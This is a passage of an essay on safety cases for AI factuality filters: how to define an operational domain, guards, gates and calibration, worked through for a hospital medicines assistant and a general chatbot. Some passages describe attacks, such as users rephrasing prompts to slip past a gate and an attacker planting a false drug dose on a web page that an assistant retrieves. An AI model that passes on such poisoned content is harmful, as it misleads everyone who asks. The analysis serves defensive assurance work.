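
### One domain for each application

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes setting a domain for each application. She argues that without one, the risks of general models are "intractable" to evaluate because the models have so many uses. Aviation regulators certify an aircraft design against specific requirements, and no standard assessment exists for "generic" vehicles. Her taxonomy covers the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm can arise, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the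 organisation's assets. It gives 17 examples of application areas, from law to human health. She wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

The same machine can pose quite different risks in different settings. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it needs limits on the force it uses around frail people, while in a factory the most important protection may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance. The paper also describes an electric motor that a carmaker could fit to each wheel, to the rear axle or in other arrangements, which is harder to analyse for every possible vehicle than for one actual design. A factuality filter sold with a preset threshold would have the same problem, because each buyer's users ask different questions.

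The BIG argument divides the overall safety claim into one about behaviour inside the defined operating context and another about behaviour outside it. It also requires data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A developer who balances a calibration set by oversampling rare cases has to weight them back to their real share.

Naming an application doesn't establish how often each kind of request occurs in it. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested four general language models in one defined application, the voice control of a car, using 30 spoken commands, ten each for highways, intersections and parking. One model refused an instruction to stop, and some took many seconds to respond. The researchers say their tests are evidence that such failures exist, and that they did not try to estimate how often the failures would occur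 in daily driving. The equal split wouldn't allow such an estimate anyway, because most people spend less than a third of their driving time parking.

Users of a general chatbot choose the application by what they type, and can move from law to health within one message. A provider could complete all 17 assessments and still not know what share of next month's traffic each one covers.

### Domains built around a guard

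Bloomfield and Rushby suggest making each domain small enough for a simple, trustworthy component to protect it. This component, which they call a guard, is usually conventional software whose behaviour engineers can verify. In heavy traffic, a car's guard might be a forward-looking radar connected to the emergency brake. On a highway, it might use cameras to look further ahead and reduce the car's speed. Each guard has a micro-domain that matches what it can detect and do, and a separate detector selects the guard for the current conditions.

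A medicines assistant could have a guard that looks up the drug in the hospital's formulary, its list of approved medicines, and blocks any answer that gives more than the listed maximum dose. The rate of excessive doses would then depend on the formulary and the lookup, so the developer wouldn't need to know how often nurses ask about each drug.

Few questions have a guard like this. Conventional software can compare a dose with a limit or check whether code compiles, but it can't judge whether a summary of a lease is fair. The detector also has to be reliable, because the guard never runs on a question the detector misses. Bloomfield and Rushby think recognising driving conditions may be simple enough to do without AI. But recognising "how much can she have?" as a dose question takes a language model. They accept that guards for language models often need AI to understand the context.

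### Domains inferred from data

Christensen and colleagues infer a domain from records instead of writing it down. For a new flight state, their method calculates its closeness to each record, a number that is 1 at the record itself and falls toward 0 with distance. It then combines the closeness values a₁ to a_N into a single affinity:

A = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − a_N).

If a state has closeness 0.6 to one record, 0.5 to another and 0 to the rest, its affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A state belongs to the domain if its affinity reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold by conformal calibration on held-out records, so that the method wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of future in-domain states.

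The method was tested on two preliminary versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with 622,110 records for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones. When 10% wrongful exclusions were allowed, the thresholds were about 0.99. More than 99% of the test states it admitted belonged to the known domain. But it admitted only 59% of the test states in the known vertical domain and 46% in the horizontal one, because the recorded states didn't cover large parts of either.

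Excluding too much from the domain is safer than excluding too little, but a public assistant that did so would turn away many reasonable questions. Christensen and colleagues warn that the inferred domain shows where data are dense, not which conditions are safe, and they haven't tested it on shifted data. Setting the threshold by conformal calibration also assumes that future traffic is exchangeable with the records, so a developer can't use the result as evidence that the two will be similar.

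A domain would be much harder to state for text than for flight states, which a fairly short list of numbers can describe. Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction uses prompt embeddings of 384 numbers each. One of Christensen and colleagues' artificial tests used sparse data with only five numbers per point. With the affinity threshold fixed at 0.5, the inferred region's overlap with the true domain was below 3% at one width setting and as high as 59% at another.

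More simply, a developer can use data to define the domain as one product's traffic in one period, such as all conversations in September. This definition includes prompt frequencies, and the developer can sample directly from the log. Strictly, though, it covers only September's conversations, in which users have already received their answers. If the developer extends it to October, every October prompt belongs to the domain by definition, so no prompt can be refused for falling outside it.

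### New uses, adaptation and attacks

After release, users find new uses for a system, adapt to its filter and sometimes attack it. The definitions cope with this differently:

| How the developer sets the domain | New uses | Adaptation to the filter | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No domain | No bound applies to them | No bound applies | Testers can look for failures but can't state a rate |
| Per application | Outside the domain until someone assesses them | Changes the mix inside the domain | Attackers can disguise a prompt as part of the application |
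| Around a guard | Unprotected unless the detector refuses them | The guard still blocks the errors it checks for | Attackers can try to mislead the detector |
| Inferred from records | Excluded if they look unfamiliar | Reworded prompts may look familiar | Attackers can imitate familiar prompts |
| One product's traffic in one period | Change the average unnoticed | Changes the average until the next sample | The sample may contain none |

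Users don't have to keep to a system's stated purpose. Microsoft presented its Twitter chatbot Tay as an experiment in "casual and playful conversation". Bloomfield and Rushby recount that in less than a day hostile users had trained it to produce racist messages, and that the company had to shut it down.

Unplanned use also occurs in narrow, professional settings. Habli and colleagues describe intensive care units where the standard procedure requires a written prescription before a nurse gives a drug. In an emergency, a doctor may tell the nurse to give the drug immediately, leaving the prescription to be written later. An assistant designed around the standard procedure would still receive questions about patients whose prescriptions weren't yet on record. These questions fall within the approved application, but a calibration set based on the procedure would contain none of them.

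When users adapt to the filter, their prompts change even if their needs stay the same. For example, nurses might ask again for a deleted dose, or start pasting in a figure and asking whether it is right.

An average over ordinary traffic cannot describe how the filter performs against a person who chooses prompts because they make it fail. How much this matters depends on who receives the false answer. Someone who tricks an assistant into a false statement about the Moon mostly misleads himself. But if an attacker plants a false drug dose on a web page that the assistant retrieves, everyone who asks about that drug may receive it. Their prompts would look ordinary, so checking prompts alone wouldn't reveal the attack.

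### Enforcing the domain with a gate

A developer can enforce a domain with a gate, a classifier that admits in-domain prompts and either refuses the rest or sends them to a person. The calibration cases must pass through the same gate. If the incoming prompts are exchangeable, and the developer samples them at random and keeps those the gate admits, the kept cases are exchangeable with the next admitted prompt because the gate applies the same fixed rule to each. The developer has to finish adjusting the gate before drawing the sample and give the gate the same context it will have in live use.

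Experts who pick suitable questions by hand will include oddly worded ones that the gate would reject and leave out unsuitable ones that it would let through.

Suppose the filter fails on 5% of in-domain prompts and 50% of others. Of 1,100 incoming prompts, 980 are in the domain and 120 are not, and the gate sorts all of them correctly. Users rephrase half of the 120 rejected prompts, and a third of the new versions get through. The gate has now admitted 1,000 prompts, of which 20, or 2%, are out of the domain. The filter fails on 49 of the 980 and 10 of the 20, so its error rate is 5.9% instead of 5%. If 11% of the admitted prompts were out of the domain, the error rate would be about 10%.

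If those 20 prompts had also been in the calibration sample, calibration would have set a stricter threshold to keep the overall rate at 5%. The bound therefore holds when such prompts are as common in use as in calibration, though users lose some text to the stricter threshold, and it fails if they become more common after calibration.

The amount of leakage depends on the product as well as the gate. The table assumes that the gate admits 95% of in-domain prompts and 2% of all others, with the same failure rates as before:

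| In-domain share of incoming prompts | Out-of-domain share of admitted prompts | Error rate among admitted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 5.1% |
| 24% | 6.3% | 7.8% |
| 5% | 28.6% | 17.9% |

The first row could describe a specialised tool for hospital staff. The second row matches the share of ChatGPT messages that sought information in June 2025, so it suggests what might happen if a general assistant used this gate to select factual questions. The last row could represent a single subject within a general assistant.

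Leakage is at least quick to monitor, because deciding whether a question is about medicines takes much less time than checking the answer. If 2% of admitted prompts are outside the domain, a random sample of 500 will usually give an estimate within about 1.3 percentage points of that. But the gate doesn't control the mix of questions within the domain. Questions about drug interactions could rise from 10% to 50% of admitted prompts even if the gate made no mistakes.

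### A claim for a hospital medicines assistant

A safety case, as Habli and colleagues explain, sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for one particular use in one particular setting. The representativeness claim is the part that connects the calibration set to actual use. For a medicines assistant at an imaginary hospital, the claim and the bound that depends on it might read:

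> The 1,000 calibration questions are a random sample of the questions that ward staff asked the medicines assistant in September 2026 and that version 3 of the gate admitted. Until 31 December 2026, the gate will admit the same mix of questions, with the same kinds of context. The hospital will not change the model, its settings, the formulary or the marking guide. On average over questions and calibration samples, at most 5% of filtered answers will contain a claim that a hospital pharmacist using the guide would mark as false.

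The hospital could collect the questions during a pilot in which pharmacists check every answer before staff use it. Under the ordinary conformal rule, the filter can fail on up to 49 of the 1,000 answers. If the hospital wants 95% confidence that the filter calibrated on this sample meets the target, the limit is 38. Pharmacists would need about 83 hours to mark the answers at five minutes each.

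The hospital also needs evidence that future use of the assistant will resemble its use in September. It can audit the gate, compare the mix of questions from week to week during the pilot, and watch how staff use the assistant on the wards, including in emergencies. It has to show that the on-call pharmacist will answer the questions the gate rejects, even overnight.

Several events would invalidate the claim. A shortage of a common antibiotic could bring many questions about substitutes, all within the domain. A children's ward, where doses depend on body weight, might join. The supplier might also update the model, and Feakins and colleagues note that companies building on general models have little control over how those models are developed and tested. The hospital therefore needs a contract that fixes the model version.

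The hospital can also recheck 200 filtered answers, chosen at random, each month. If the true error rate is 5%, it would expect ten errors and would find 17 or more only about 2% of the time. It could therefore commit in advance to withdrawing the claim if it finds 17 or more. Otherwise the claim expires on 31 December, or earlier if the hospital adopts a new formulary.

The assistant could still be unsafe even if the claim is true, because one answer in twenty may contain a false statement, and some false statements about medicines can kill. McDermid and colleagues mention targets for conventional safety-critical systems of one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours, and 1,000 labels are far too few to demonstrate such a rate. The full safety case would have to address the most dangerous errors separately, for example with the guard for maximum doses.

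### The same claim for a general chatbot

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives a template for the main claim in a safety case for an advanced AI system. The template has a blank for the "operational context", and one of the paper's examples is public release through an API. This may be enough for the paper's claim that the system doesn't cause a catastrophe. But it describes how people reach the model, and an error rate depends on what they ask it.

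With the hospital's wording adapted to a public chatbot, the claim would begin: "The calibration set is a random sample of {prompts} that {users} sent to the chatbot in September 2026." Several parts have no good entry:

| Part of the claim | Hospital assistant | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | One version, fixed by contract | Can be filled in, with a separate entry for each model and setting |
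| Calibration period | September 2026 | Can be filled in |
| Users | Ward staff | Anyone, including people whose conversations the developer can't sample |
| Prompts | Medicines questions that the gate admits | Anything |
| Context | Ward questions and the hospital's own records | Any file, web page or earlier conversation |
| Standard for a false claim | The formulary and a marking guide | No single reference, and none for stories or opinions |
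| Future mix of prompts | Stable enough to monitor for listed changes | Unknown |
| Response outside the domain | The on-call pharmacist | None, because no prompt is outside |
| Expiry | 31 December or a listed event | Any date, with no clear reason to choose it |

The parts of the operational domain that can be filled in support a claim about the past. The developer could state that in September, the filter failed on at most 5% of responses in the conversations it could sample and grade. This measurement is useful, and competitors could publish the same one. To bound the error rate for October, the developer would also need a limit on how much the mix of conversations can change. If the total variation distance between the two months were at most 0.05, the error rate could rise to as much as 10%. But nobody can measure this distance in full, and a single new feature, such as an image tool,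 can change what people ask for.

The developer also can't write a useful list of events that would defeat the claim. The hospital knows that questions from a children's ward are new. On a public chatbot, a surge in tax questions or a new trend of uploading X-rays may double the error rate without contradicting anything in the claim. The developer would discover the increase only by labelling another sample, after users had read the answers.

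A developer could instead publish separate claims for a few subjects, such as medicines and tax, each with its own gate, marking standard and expiry date. This seems the most promising option for a general chatbot, but the gates would have to be extremely accurate. If a subject makes up 5% of traffic and its gate admits 95% of those prompts, keeping off-subject prompts below 2% of those admitted means wrongly admitting no more than about one in a thousand of all other prompts. The chatbot would also have to mark which answers each claim covered, and most answers would have no mark.
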